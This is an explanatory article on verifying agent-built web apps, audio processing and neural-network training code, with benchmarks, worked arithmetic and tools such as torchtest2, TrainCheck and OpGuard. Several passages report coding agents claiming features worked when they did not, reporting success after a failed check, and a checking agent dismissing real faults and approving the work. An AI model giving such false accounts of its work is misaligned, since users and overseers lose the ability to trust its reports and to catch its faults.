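| The page isn't blank | The server sends a file, but the browser draws nothing |
| The console shows no errors | Something has crashed behind a normal-looking screen |
| The screenshot differs from the last one | The agent's edit never reached the screen |
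| A scripted click has its effect | The page looks right, but its controls do nothing |

The console is a log in which the browser records errors for developers. Most users never open it.

### Checks on a loaded page

Checking whether a generated application starts catches few failures, because most now do. In *WebCraftBench* (2026), 9 of the 369 applications that Claude Opus 5 generated (2.4%) failed to deploy, for reasons such as missing files or a wrong port number. Even when the server responds, the user may see nothing. Many applications send the same nearly empty file for every address and rely on a program in the browser to draw the page. The server returns code 200, which means success, even if that program crashes at once.

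A blank-page check catches that crash but gives little evidence that the application works. In *UI2App*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave six models screenshots of 95 applications and asked for working copies. A copy passed the first test if it built without errors and its home page showed meaningful content. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 95.8% of the time on the first attempt, and every time after up to three rounds of repairs. It also had the best score for whether the buttons, forms and lists worked, but that score was only 36.8 out of 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose pages looked most like the originals, scored 8.1. Low scores are less surprising because the models had to guess the behavior from still pictures, but a blank-page check would have passed nearly all of these applications.

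Some errors appear in the console but not on the page. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, describes a journal application with a button labeled "Generate AI Summary". When the request failed, the agent's code caught the error and wrote it to the console, while the page displayed "Generating…" indefinitely. A script would find this error only after clicking the button, so it should keep reading the console during the later checks. Healthy pages also log harmless errors, such as a missing icon, so somebody has to list the ones to ignore.

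Crashes make up a smaller share of failures in stronger models. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend an application over many requests, used a language model to sort failed tests by cause. Build errors and crashes accounted for 13.7–17.3% of failures for three Claude models, but 2.2% for the stronger Claude Fable 5. A larger share of Fable 5's failures were wrong values and wrong styling, which produce no console errors.

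To compare screenshots, a script counts the pixels whose color has changed by more than a small amount. As with a program's output, the task determines whether the screenshot should change. Different computers draw fonts slightly differently, so both screenshots should come from the same setup. The script should also cover clocks and other parts of the page that change on their own.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used this kind of comparison in *ScreenProof* to test whether a model damages pages while repairing them. They gave gpt-6.1-sol the code and a screenshot of 85 pages with one small fault each and 40 pages with none. It fixed 95% of the faults without harming the rest of those pages, but it also altered 12% of the pages that needed no repair, counting only pages where more than 1% of the pixels changed. On a phone screen of 375 by 812 pixels, 1% is the area of a square about 55 pixels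 wide, so that threshold would miss a wrong digit in a price.

### Interfaces that only look functional

A new screenshot can differ from the old one in all the expected ways and still show a broken page. *Babysitting the Agent* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an agent's redesign of the festival pages in a live-music social app. All 543 automated tests passed and the screenshots looked fine, so Meiklejohn merged the work. On the live site, the large banner was a solid black rectangle, and clicking a festival's card did nothing because the agent had reused a component that silently dropped the click action. Comparing screenshots would not have helped, since a redesign is supposed to look different. A script that clicked one card would have found the missing click action in seconds.

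Over two weeks, Meiklejohn logged 56 notable agent failures. In 27 of them, the agent said something worked and the user found it didn't. Meiklejohn also wrote 52 new automatic rules during those weeks, each in response to an incident, but such false claims still made up about half of the failures. The log covers one project and only the failures Meiklejohn considered worth recording, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

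An engineer at Anthropic saw the same thing after asking a single agent to build a program for making video games. The editor opened and the game characters appeared on the screen, but they didn't respond to input because their connection to the game engine was broken. Nothing on the screen indicated the broken connection.

Replit, whose agent builds applications for people who mostly don't program, measured how common such faults are. It found that more than 30% of individual features were broken when first generated, according to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a collection of case studies. If each feature fails independently 30% of the time, an application with ten features has about a 3% chance of working completely (0.7^10 ≈ 0.03). Users had trouble finding the faults because they couldn't read the code and found testing by hand tedious. Replit first analyzed the code, ran it, and tested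 its functions and server requests separately, then moved to tests in a browser. Its agent now clicks through each application as a user would and tries to fix the faults it finds.

*VISTA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) had 14 agent systems build applications from designs in which people had marked every control and what it should do. In an audit of 12 of these systems, 90.1% of the web applications had at least one control that didn't respond. The designs average about 325 marked controls per application, so an application can be included in that 90.1% even if nearly all its controls work, and even a small error rate in the test would produce some false verdicts in nearly every application. The systems' average scores are more informative, at 0.64 out of 1 for putting controls in the right place and 0.54 for making them work.

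### What a click should change

A script that clicks a button also needs to check that the click worked. Guo and colleagues first checked whether the page's address changed, and compared the results with the judgments of people who saw screenshots from before and after. The two agreed 50% of the time, slightly less than expected by chance given how often each verdict occurred. Many applications change their content without changing the address, and sometimes the address changes but the browser shows only a fallback page. Checking whether the content changed as expected raised agreement to 88%. The comparison covered only 24 controls, but the reason for the difference probably applies to most modern web applications.

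If the script clicks through the whole application in one sequence, one broken tab makes every later step fail. In *Looks Right, Works Right*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) avoided this in a test of 29 mobile applications by opening the right page directly before each click. This makes the cause of each failure clear, but it can miss a fault that appears only between pages, such as a shopping cart that empties when the user leaves the store page. Chen and colleagues found such faults especially common. On interactions whose effect has to last from one page to the next, the best of six models scored 15.8 out of 100, and the others scored at most 3.5.

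A success message is a poor sign that a click worked. *Your Coding Agent Should Watch Its Own Work Run* (2026) includes an exercise with a small form for saving notes and several deliberately broken versions of it. In one, the page displays "Saved N001" but the server stores nothing. In another, the server stores the note under the wrong number. A script that waits for the message would pass both versions, but reading the stored record, and reading it again after reloading the page, catches the faults. In a third version, the correct record is already stored but a colored panel covers the Submit button. A check of the stored data alone would pass this version, and only trying to click the button reveals the fault.

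A click can change the stored data and still produce the wrong result. *JoyFrontBench* (2026) describes a finance application that met 90% of its graded requirements. When the user entered a negative amount for a transfer, the application silently made it positive and continued to the confirmation step. A script would find this error only if someone had thought to test a negative amount.

Scripted clicks also raise false alarms. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) tested a browser-testing agent on 10 working and 10 broken applications, with two tests for each. The agent correctly failed the broken applications in all 20 tests but also failed the working ones in 5 of 20. In one case, it was told to click a calculator's "add" button and looked for the word "Add", but the button was labeled "+".

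The test is small, but if its rates held, checking 1,000 features would produce 300 real alarms and 175 false ones at Replit's figure of 30% broken features. If 2% were broken, it would produce 20 real alarms and 245 false ones.

Whoever runs the checks also has to confirm that they ran. In 8.3% of the development records that Guo and colleagues audited, the agent reported success after a check had failed. One agent's test script stopped because a download tool was missing, but the agent still reported at the end that the login and the pages worked. A mistake in a check can also let it pass without testing anything. The note-form exercise's author had a script that rated web pages on speed, accessibility and other qualities. An early version skipped any missing score, so a page with no accessibility score could pass.

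Anthropic's engineer had a second agent check the work by using Playwright to click through the application and test its stored data. One stage of the game maker had to meet 27 separate conditions. In this version, the user could actually move a character and play. The whole system, which also included a planning agent, cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent. At first, the checking agent found real problems but then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. Making it stricter took several rounds of changes to its instructions, and it still missed faults in features buried deep in the interface. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of earlier work at Anthropic, notes that agents also have trouble seeing the browser's own alert boxes, so they can miss a fault that appears only there.

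### Which checks would catch the known patterns

DAPLab's researchers built more than 15 applications with five coding tools, using the versions available in November 2025. They recorded hundreds of failures and sorted them into nine patterns. Their examples show how far up the list of checks an operator has to go:

| Pattern | DAPLab's example | Cheapest check likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A calendar shows its days in one vertical line | Someone looks at a screenshot |
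| Application state | Dragging a task leaves the list in the wrong order | Scripted drag, then compare the order |
| Business rules | A 10% discount applies to single items, not the whole order | Scripted purchase with a known total |
| Data | An update uses the wrong one of two ID numbers | Scripted update, then read the record |
| Outside services | A made-up access key fails, and a stock summary appears | Two clicks with different journal entries |
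| Security | Ordinary users receive information meant for administrators | Scripted login as an ordinary user |
| Repeated code | Two functions contain the same setup code | None in the browser |
| Awareness of the codebase | The agent rewrites a function that a library already provides | None in the browser |
| Error handling | The page is stuck at "Generating…" | Click, then read the console |

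The third column is a judgment based on the examples, since DAPLab didn't test any checks. None of the nine examples would stop the server from answering or leave the page blank. In the stock summary example, even a click visibly changes the page, because a plausible sentence ("Today was a good day…") appears. The fault shows only when a second, very different journal entry produces the same sentence. This comparison takes one more click and doesn't require knowing what a good summary would be.

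### Can a model judge a screenshot?

A script would need a rule about calendars to catch the misplaced one, while a person sees the problem immediately. Models that accept images could in principle do the same for every page, but *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for caution. Its 544 questions are easy for people, but at least one model had already failed each question or a close variant. The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. Of all the wrong answers, 73% were errors of visual perception. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths in an image (31% of wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). Partly hidden objects were another recurring cause.

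A screenshot check relies on the same skills, such as seeing whether a label overlaps a button or whether a list has nine rows or ten. More thinking time helps little. When Kelly and colleagues cut the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3 on vision tasks. This score counts a group of four similar questions as solved only if the model answers all of them correctly four times in a row. A nightly check needs that kind of consistency. On vision tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 90% and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 62%, but most of the exam's images are not application screenshots, so the scores don't carry over directly.

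Sun and colleagues tested the matter on phone screens. They made one small change to the code of each faulty page, such as letting text run off the edge, and asked models to mark anything wrong without seeing the original:

| Model | Clean generated pages it flagged | Real screenshots without faults it flagged | General faults it located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 18% | 18% | 38% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 36% | 38% | 45% |
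| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 62% | 49% |
| ProofJudge | 9% | 2% | 59% |

General faults are those visible in any design, such as overlaps and broken images. Sun and colleagues trained a small model, ProofJudge, for this task. It costs about $0.04 per 1,000 pages, compared with $4.42 for Gemini 4 Argon.

If 50 of 1,000 generated pages have a general fault, Gemini 4 Argon would locate about 19 and flag 171 clean pages. ProofJudge would locate about 30 and flag about 86 clean pages, partly because it was trained on faults made in the same way as those in the test. On 600 real Android screenshots from an older collection, half with display problems, Gemini 4 Argon was right 84% of the time and ProofJudge 73%.

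Combining the two kinds of model can reduce false alarms, but it can also miss more faults. When gpt-6.1-sol checked only the pages that ProofJudge had flagged, which were 42% of all pages, it flagged 1% of the clean real screenshots instead of 38%. The share of faults it located also fell, from 37% to 28%.

A still picture also can't show whether anything works. In *Cookie-Bench* (2026), an automated judge given the source code and one screenshot of simulations, such as moving physics models, agreed with people 73% of the time about looks but only 47% about function. Models' judgments of looks alone come fairly close to people's. In *Vision2Web* (2026), a model's rankings of page designs had a correlation of 0.66 with human rankings, compared with 0.78 between people.

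An operator can test a judge before trusting it. Wu and colleagues asked a model to rank copies of a design by how closely they matched it, and secretly included the original among the copies. If the model didn't rank the original first, it clearly wasn't comparing properly, so they discarded its ranking.

### Sound: the spectrum and the null test

A screenshot can't capture sound. Anthropic's engineer also had the agents build a browser-based music studio, which took about four hours and cost $124. In its second round of testing, the checking agent reported that the record button switched on and off but captured nothing from the microphone. Anthropic notes that Claude can't hear, which made the checking agent's feedback on musical taste less useful. But a script can measure many audio faults without hearing or taste.

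The simplest audio checks resemble those for a web page. They confirm that the file exists, has the expected length and isn't silent. To test the record button, a script could play a known tone into a simulated microphone and check whether the recording contains it.

Digital sound is a long list of numbers called samples, often 48,000 for each second. In a *null test*, the script subtracts the old sound from the new one, sample by sample:

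*d*[*n*] = *new*[*n*] − *old*[*n*]

If the two audio files are identical, subtracting one from the other gives all zeros, which is silence. That is correct only if the task was supposed to leave the sound unchanged, for example while speeding up the code.

The null test is so sensitive that it can raise false alarms. If an edit delays a 4,000 Hz tone by a single sample, which nobody would hear, the difference is still about half as strong as the tone itself. Some programs also add a little random noise when they save a file, so two exports of the same music never cancel completely. A script should line up the two sounds before subtracting and allow a small remainder.

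A *spectrum* shows how strong a sound is at each frequency. Comparing spectra avoids the problem with delays, because a short delay leaves the strength of each frequency almost unchanged. But the comparison misses some serious errors that the null test would catch, such as an agent accidentally reversing a whole recording, which leaves every frequency exactly as strong as before.

### A filter at the wrong frequency

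Suppose an agent has to add a low-pass filter, which lets low frequencies through and weakens high ones. The task calls for a first-order filter, the gentlest common type, with a cutoff at 1,000 Hz, but the agent sets it to 1,200 Hz. The program runs, the file plays, and the music sounds duller, as it should.

Engineers measure such changes in decibels (dB). A reduction of 3 dB halves the power of a sound, and one of 10 dB leaves a tenth of it. For a first-order filter with cutoff *f*c, the reduction at frequency *f* is

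10 × log₁₀(1 + (*f* / *f*c)²) dB.

At 4,000 Hz, the correct filter gives 10 × log₁₀(1 + 4²) = 12.3 dB. The agent's filter gives 10 × log₁₀(1 + 3.33²) = 10.8 dB. The same formula gives the values at other frequencies:

| Test tone | Cutoff at 1,000 Hz (correct) | Cutoff at 1,200 Hz (wrong) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 Hz | 1.0 dB | 0.7 dB | 0.3 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 3.0 dB | 2.3 dB | 0.7 dB |
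| 2,000 Hz | 7.0 dB | 5.8 dB | 1.2 dB |
| 4,000 Hz | 12.3 dB | 10.8 dB | 1.5 dB |

A change check might require the sound at 4,000 Hz to change by more than 3 dB. This would catch a filter that the agent forgot to connect, but it passes both filters in the table and any other filter with a cutoff below about 4,010 Hz. Raising the threshold to 11 dB would catch this error, but a cutoff of 500 Hz, which removes far too much, would still pass.

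The better check compares the measured reduction with the expected one and allows an error of 0.5 dB. At 4,000 Hz it accepts only cutoffs between about 940 and 1,060 Hz, so it catches the agent's mistake. It takes almost no extra computation, since the script plays the same tone and takes the same measurement. The extra work is writing down the expected value, which here takes one line of arithmetic. For a request such as "make the voice warmer", there is no way to calculate an expected value.

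The test tone also has to be above about 740 Hz for the difference between the two filters to exceed the tolerance. At 500 Hz, they differ by only 0.3 dB, so even the stricter check would pass the wrong one.

A null test, which subtracts the original sound from the filtered one, doesn't help here because the correct and wrong filters leave nearly the same remainder. At 4,000 Hz, it is 97% as strong as the original tone with the correct filter and 96% with the wrong one. Subtracting the output of a filter known to be correct works much better, though somebody has to build that filter first. A correct result leaves silence, and the wrong cutoff leaves a remainder about 27 dB below the original tone.

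The expected curve can cause false alarms. The formula describes an ideal analog filter, and digital filters depart from it at high frequencies. At 48,000 samples per second, a correct filter designed with the bilinear transform, a common method, is within 0.2 dB of the formula at 4,000 Hz but 0.8 dB away at 8,000 Hz, where it would fail the check. The script should either test only the lower tones or use the formula for the digital design.

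## Neural network training: did the weights change?

Like the wrong audio filter, a mistake in the code that trains a neural network often produces a plausible result. A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into a prediction using millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its *weights*. Training adjusts them in many small steps:

1. The program runs a *batch*, a small group of examples, through the network.
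2. It calculates the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are.
3. It works out the *gradient*, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly.
4. The *optimizer*, another part of the program, moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version, the new weight is the old weight minus the learning rate times the gradient.

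A bug can exclude some weights from this loop without raising an error. A programmer may define a layer, a group of weights that forms one stage of the network, and forget to call it. Or they may create the optimizer first and then replace the network's last layer to suit a new task. The optimizer still holds the old layer's weights, so the new layer's weights never change.

The loss still falls in both cases, because training still updates the other weights. For example, a network with only two weights might predict *w*₁ × *w*₂, with a target of 6 and a loss of (6 − *w*₁*w*₂)². If *w*₁ is 2 and *w*₂ is 1, the loss is 16, and the gradients are −8 and −16. With a learning rate of 0.1, a correct step moves the weights to 2.8 and 2.6, and the loss falls to 1.6. If the optimizer is missing *w*₂, only *w*₁ moves, but the loss still falls to 10.2, so someone who sees only this run has no reason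 to suspect a problem.

The obvious check is to copy the weights, take one training step, and list every group of weights that is identical to its copy. Here, it would flag *w*₂.

### Five checks on nearly 300 models

Gwardys (2026) compared this check with four others in *torchtest2*. torchtest2 is a free tool that runs 18 checks on a single batch, for networks written with the PyTorch library. Gwardys seeded 17 kinds of bug, one at a time, in 103 models, nearly all from three popular collections. Not every bug fits every model, so this produced 1,411 faulty models.

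Each faulty model had a counterpart that was identical except that it lacked the bug. A check counted as catching the bug only if it raised an alarm on the faulty model and not on its counterpart, since an alarm on both is not evidence of the bug.

The 103 models had also helped Gwardys find and fix mistakes in torchtest2. To test it fairly, Gwardys froze the tool and repeated the experiment on 191 models from families that had played no part in its development. The table gives the results for familiar models first and unseen models second:

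| Check | What it requires | Bugs caught | Healthy models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke test | One training step runs and gives a finite loss | 3%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Fit one batch | The loss falls by at least 10% in 100 steps on the same batch | 24%, 22% | 2%, 0% |
| Weight change | Every trainable weight group changes in one step, and the outputs are finite | 44%, 40% | 18%, 24% |
| Training monitor | No warning signs in 100 steps, such as exploding gradients or a flat loss | 43%, 48% | 23%, 13% |
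| torchtest2 | No failure in any of its checks | 78%, 78% | 4%, 6% |

The smoke test caught so few bugs because nearly all the seeded ones still let the program run. Most of the bugs it caught involved a loss that wasn't a single number, which stops PyTorch from taking the step. The results for unseen models don't include that kind of bug.

Fitting one batch is common advice for debugging a network, and it works when nothing can learn. It does poorly when only part of the network is broken, as the results for some of the bugs in the familiar models show:

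| Seeded bug | Fit one batch | Weight change | Training monitor | torchtest2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The learning rate is zero | 89% | 82% | 77% | 96% |
| The program never calls a layer | 0% | 82% | 77% | 96% |
| The optimizer is missing the last layer | 5% | 82% | 77% | 96% |
| A layer that should stay fixed is trained | 0% | 0% | 1% | 89% |
| The model ignores the marks that separate text from padding | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
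| Examples in a batch affect each other | 0% | 0% | 1% | 65% |
| Dropout stays on after training | 0% | 0% | 2% | 3% |

*Dropout* randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and leaving it on afterwards makes the predictions random. torchtest2 usually detects this, but it issues a warning instead of a failure because some programmers leave dropout on deliberately. Counting new warnings as catches raises its detection rate for this bug to 73%, and its overall rate to about 90% on both sets of models. However, it also raises the share of healthy models flagged with a warning or a failure, to 30% of the familiar ones and 23% of the unseen ones.

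The overall rates depend heavily on which bugs Gwardys chose. The weight-change check caught between 78% and 93% of eight kinds of bug and at most 5% of the other nine, so its overall rate of 44% mostly reflects how often each kind appeared. torchtest2 also had an advantage, because it contains at least one check designed for each kind of bug. Gwardys wrote torchtest2, the bugs, and the version of the training monitor used in the comparison. The comparison is a more reliable guide to which bugs each check can detect than to how many it would catch in practice.

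### When an unchanged weight is correct

The weight-change check flagged every familiar model with an uncalled layer. Its score is only 82% because it also flagged the healthy twin in the remaining cases.

Many of these false alarms come from branches that start switched off. Suppose part of a network computes *x* + *a* × (*w* × *x*), and the programmer sets *a* to zero at the start to make early training more stable. The gradient for *w* is proportional to *a*, so it is zero and *w* doesn't change in the first step. The gradient for *a* isn't zero, so *a* changes in that step, and *w* usually starts to change in the second. Comparing the weights after ten steps instead of one would avoid these false alarms with little extra compute.

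More training steps won't change weights that the task never uses. The text model CANINE has 20 groups of weights that a different version of the model needs, and they never change when the model learns to classify text. Rounding can also hide a change. In the image model EdgeNeXt, some updates were so small that the computer rounded them away.

torchtest2 uses the gradient to tell these cases apart:

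- If a group of weights has no gradient at all, nothing connects it to the loss, and the check fails.
- If the gradient is exactly zero, the tool issues a warning, because the branch may simply be switched off.
- If the gradient isn't zero but the weights stay the same, the optimizer is probably at fault, and the check fails. After the EdgeNeXt case, Gwardys changed this to a warning when the gradient is vanishingly small.

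It also compares the list of weights in the model with the list in the optimizer, which directly reveals a replaced last layer.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 new training programs contain one of the seeded bugs. At the rates for unseen models, the weight-change check would flag 64 of the faulty programs and about 212 of the healthy ones. torchtest2 would flag 83 of the faulty programs and about 52 of the healthy ones. These figures count every alarm, since a new program has no bug-free counterpart to compare it with. If an earlier version of the program is known to work, an operator can run the check on both versions and look only at the new alarms. Gwardys recommends reading the tool's reports this way.

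Some alarms on "healthy" models were also correct. Fourteen of the unseen models failed a check in at least one of three repetitions, and Gwardys examined them all. Eight had real faults, including three language models that ignored the padding mask, so filler tokens changed their predictions. Five were false alarms, and Gwardys's test setup caused the remaining one.

An early version of torchtest2 did much worse. It wrongly failed 21 of the 103 healthy models, even though it had passed its own tests and a first trial on randomly generated networks. A new check for an agent's training runs is therefore worth trying on several real runs known to be good before anyone relies on it.

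The whole set of checks took a median of one second and at most ten seconds on a laptop with a graphics card. For a language model with 91 million weights, it took six seconds, which is about 50 times as long as one training step but adds very little time before an overnight run.

### Images that changed each other's predictions

A trained network should normally give the same prediction for an image whatever other images happen to be in the batch. torchtest2 tests this invariant in three steps:

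1. Run a batch of *N* examples through the network and save the outputs.
2. Replace the first example with a copy of the second.
3. Run the batch again and compare the outputs for examples 2 to *N*, which should be the same as before.

The weight-change check can't detect a violation, since all the weights may be training normally.

This test found a real bug in GCViT, an image model in the widely used library timm. GCViT divides each image into windows and gives every window a summary of the whole image, called a *global query*. With two images, A and B, and two windows per image, the program should match them like this:

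| Window | Correct query | Query the program used |
|---|---|---|
| A, first window | A | A |
| A, second window | A | B |
| B, first window | B | A |
| B, second window | B | B |

The programmer used a function that repeats the whole list of queries (A, B, A, B) instead of one that repeats each query in turn (A, A, B, B), so half the windows in this example receive a summary of the wrong picture.

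Gwardys confirmed the bug by running images alone and then in a batch of four. The model's raw scores, whose average size was 0.21, differed by up to 0.01 between the two runs. In a similar model without the bug, they differed by at most 0.0000001. Changing one function fixed the problem. The loss and accuracy curves would not have revealed the bug, because the model still runs and learns with it.

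The test raises some false alarms. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, compares every image in a batch with every caption by design, so users have to skip the test for it. In LowFormer, another model, the graphics card's fast, less precise arithmetic rounded an example differently depending on the other examples in the batch. Gwardys removed this false alarm by making the tool repeat suspicious comparisons with more precise arithmetic. But the tool then passed or only warned about three models with deliberately added bugs whose effects were about as small as the rounding differences.

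### Bugs outside the model

Gwardys also looked at real bugs that other researchers had collected. Of 28 PyTorch cases from the programming forum Stack Overflow, 13 crashed the program and 6 were questions rather than bugs. The other 9 were silent bugs. Three of those were of a kind that a tool like torchtest2 could detect, and torchtest2 flagged all three.

In the other six, the fault was in the code around the model. One program shuffled the inputs and the correct answers separately, so the network learned from answers that belonged to other examples. Every weight would still change in such a run.

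A second collection held 18 silent training errors, and again the checks could have caught only 3. Gwardys recreated two of them, and torchtest2 gave a warning for both, while the four simpler checks missed them. In one, a programmer adapting an existing network had frozen almost all of it, including the new last layer, which most needed training. The weight-change check passed because it tests only weights that are supposed to train, and the few left unfrozen did change. The check that fits one batch also passed, because the loss fell by more than 10%. torchtest2 gave a warning because it requires the loss to fall to a tenth of its starting value, and this model's loss did not fall that far.

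The other 15 errors included data lost in transfers between chips, compiler bugs, and several processes that loaded the same data because they shared a random seed. Finding these requires watching the actual training run.

### How BLOOM's copies drifted apart

One of the 18 errors affected BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights. A collaboration led by Hugging Face trained it in 2022 on 384 GPUs for about three and a half months. In Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, the engineers describe the training as "surprisingly smooth" and mention that a colleague wrote the optimizer at the last moment.

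That optimizer had a bug. BLOOM was too big for one GPU, so the program split its large layers across several. It kept a full copy of some small layers, called LayerNorm, on each of those GPUs, and these copies should always stay identical. The optimizer used *gradient clipping*, which shrinks a gradient that is too large, but it clipped the copied layers' gradients only on the first GPU.

In a simplified example, a weight of 1 has a gradient of 2 and the learning rate is 0.01. Clipping should halve the gradient on every GPU but does so only on the first. The weight becomes 0.99 on the first GPU and 0.98 on the others. A weight-change check would pass because the weight changed on every GPU, but the copies no longer match.

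According to *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the problem went unnoticed for 10 days, until the developers found it by luck while looking into another error. Merging the copies and limiting the damage took another 9 days. The loss had looked normal because each GPU kept working with its own copy. The damage appears when someone combines the parts into a single file. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model, where merging the copies raised the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

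A script could have caught this by comparing a hash of each copied layer across the GPUs after every step. But whoever wrote it would have had to know which layers should match.

### Learning the rules from good runs

TrainCheck, the tool that Jiang and colleagues built, finds such rules automatically:

1. It runs training programs that are known to work, such as official tutorials, and records function calls and changes to the model and the optimizer. It stores hashes of the weights because the weights themselves would take up too much space.
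2. It fills in five templates to produce candidate rules. One template states that two values are always equal, another that a certain event always happens during a certain function call, and a third that the program calls certain functions in a fixed order.
3. For each candidate, it collects the cases in the recordings where the rule held and the cases where it didn't.
4. It looks for a condition that separates the two groups. If it finds one, it keeps the rule with that condition attached. Otherwise it drops the rule.
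5. During a new training run, it tests each rule whenever its condition is met.

One rule that TrainCheck learned is that the optimizer's step must change the model's weights, so no one had to write the weight-change check.

The BLOOM rule shows why the fourth step matters. In recordings of a healthy run, the rule "weights on different GPUs are equal" failed 38 times for every time it held, because most layers are split and each GPU holds a different part. A method that keeps only rules that usually hold would have discarded it. TrainCheck found that the rule held whenever the program had marked the weights as not split, and kept it with that condition.

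TrainCheck learned this from a run on only two GPUs. When Jiang and colleagues recreated the bug, clipping first took effect in the second training step and TrainCheck raised an alarm in the third. It compares the copies exactly, so even a difference of 0.00000001 in a single weight triggers an alarm.

### What TrainCheck caught

Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real silent errors, 14 of which came from outside the collection of 88 errors that had guided the tool's design. TrainCheck caught 18 of the 20, each within one training step of the bug taking effect.

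Three kinds of detector that watch the loss, the accuracy and the size of the gradient caught only two errors between them, both in models that had stopped learning completely. A separate tool that checks the dimensions of data caught one error. As in Gwardys's experiment, an alarm didn't count if the corrected program also set it off.

Some of the rules that caught errors are simple enough to write by hand. In one error, the code that prepared images for the model Pixtral returned only the first item of every batch, so most of the data never reached the model. TrainCheck detected that the input and output sizes didn't match. A script could do the same by counting the items before and after this step.

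The two errors TrainCheck missed also look easy to catch with little compute. In one, training stopped too early because the program had miscalculated the number of steps. Comparing the number of steps completed with an independently calculated target would reveal this. In the other, the program left some weights out when it saved the model. Loading the saved file and comparing its hashes with those of the weights in memory would show which were missing. TrainCheck couldn't make either comparison because it doesn't track ordinary numbers or temporary variables inside functions.

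TrainCheck also depends on having suitable examples to learn from. It detected an average of 91% of the 18 errors it could catch when it learned from two earlier runs of the same program with different settings. It detected 82% with two similar programs and 76% with five random tutorials. Most of the misses involved specialized features that the examples didn't use.

Jiang and colleagues measured false alarms on 63 tutorial programs without known bugs. The false alarm rate stayed below 2% with five or six programs to learn from, and below 5% with two or three. These rates appear to be per rule, not per run. Six programs can produce about 3,000 rules, which Jiang and colleagues cut to the 100 most important. If 2% of 100 rules raise a false alarm on a healthy run, the operator has two alarms to investigate.

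Rules from a very different program produce more false alarms. Jiang and colleagues applied rules from a small network for graph data to a language model that had stopped learning. Of the 100 alarms, 52 were real. Many of the others were easy to dismiss, such as 26 about a function that the language model doesn't use. The real alarms pointed to an optimizer that held the wrong weights, because the user had created it before another library rearranged the model.

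Checking 100 rules with TrainCheck usually slowed training by less than 2%, although very small programs took up to 60% longer. Learning the rules took as long as 38 hours, but this happens before training, and the rules can be reused. TrainCheck interferes with tools that compile PyTorch programs to make them faster, so it can't check the compiled code.

### Finding the first wrong number

A rule about copies or function calls doesn't help when the arithmetic is slightly wrong. ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, ran into this problem while training a model on about a thousand GPUs. After more than 3,000 steps, an alert flagged an unusual gradient size. Experts spent five days rerunning the job and swapping parts of the program without finding the cause.

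In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced a faulty training run to a seven-year-old timing bug in PyTorch. Two operations sometimes wrote to the same place at once and corrupted a few numbers on a single GPU. The faulty run had exactly the same loss as a correct run at step 3,080. At step 3,081, when the loss was between 4 and 5, the two differed by only 0.00001, which is too little for any practical threshold on the loss to catch.

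OpGuard compares a suspect run with a reference run, such as one with an older version of the software. It records a short fingerprint of the numbers that enter and leave each operation, then matches the two recordings and reports the first operation where the fingerprints differ. Flipping a single bit in one of the numbers changes the fingerprint.

This works only if two healthy runs give exactly the same numbers, and by default they often don't. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. OpGuard therefore fixes the random seeds, the order of the data and the order in which the GPUs add up their results. It does not fix the timing of operations, because correct code should give the same result whatever the timing.

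Zhou and colleagues applied OpGuard to 20 failures at ByteDance that simpler methods had not resolved, and it led engineers to the cause in all of them. In 11 cases with good records, finding the cause had taken between 4 hours and 14 days by hand, and took 5 to 30 minutes with OpGuard. This comparison somewhat overstates the time saved, because the OpGuard times are the engineers' own estimates and cover only reading the results, not rerunning the training job.

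Exact comparison and wide coverage both mattered. With only 40 hand-placed comparison points, OpGuard located 2 of the 20 bugs exactly. It located 7 when Zhou and colleagues stopped controlling the sources of randomness and ignored differences below 0.001. It located 14 when they replaced the fingerprint with a sum of the numbers, because a sum can stay the same when a single bit changes.

On a new model, OpGuard typically flags between 2 and 10 harmless differences, such as random values in unused memory. An engineer needs two or three minutes to recognize each one and can filter it out permanently with one line. After this filtering, Zhou and colleagues saw no false alarms in the 20 cases.

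Comparing most operations makes training 25–45% slower, and comparing all of them makes it take nearly twice as long. That slowdown is acceptable when investigating a known problem but hard to justify on every run. A lighter version checks only the data that GPUs send each other and slows training by about 1%. Used during normal training, it has found 21 machines that were silently miscalculating, all of which had passed the manufacturers' health checks before the job began.

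The comparison can't reveal a bug that affects both runs in the same way, just as a nightly smoke test can't reveal a bug already present in its stored result. A replay on fewer machines can also miss a fault. One failure appeared on 1,024 machines but not in a replay on 512, because the replay left out the faulty machine.

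## Canary releases: comparing a small group with the rest

Most of the checks so far compare a new result with an older one. This is unreliable for a live service, because its measurements also change with the time of day, the day of the week and the users. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers who keep online services running, warns that a Monday release might be compared with the weekend before it. A canary release avoids the problem by running the old and new versions at the same time, for different users. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground because poisonous gas affected the birds first.

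### The procedure, step by step

Netflix and Google built Kayenta, a free program that automates the comparison. *Introducing Kayenta* (Kaul and Phillips) describes how it works together with Spinnaker, a tool for releasing software:

1. Send a small share of the traffic, such as 1%, to the new version. This group is the canary.
2. Start a fresh copy of the old version, called the baseline, and give it the same amount of traffic.
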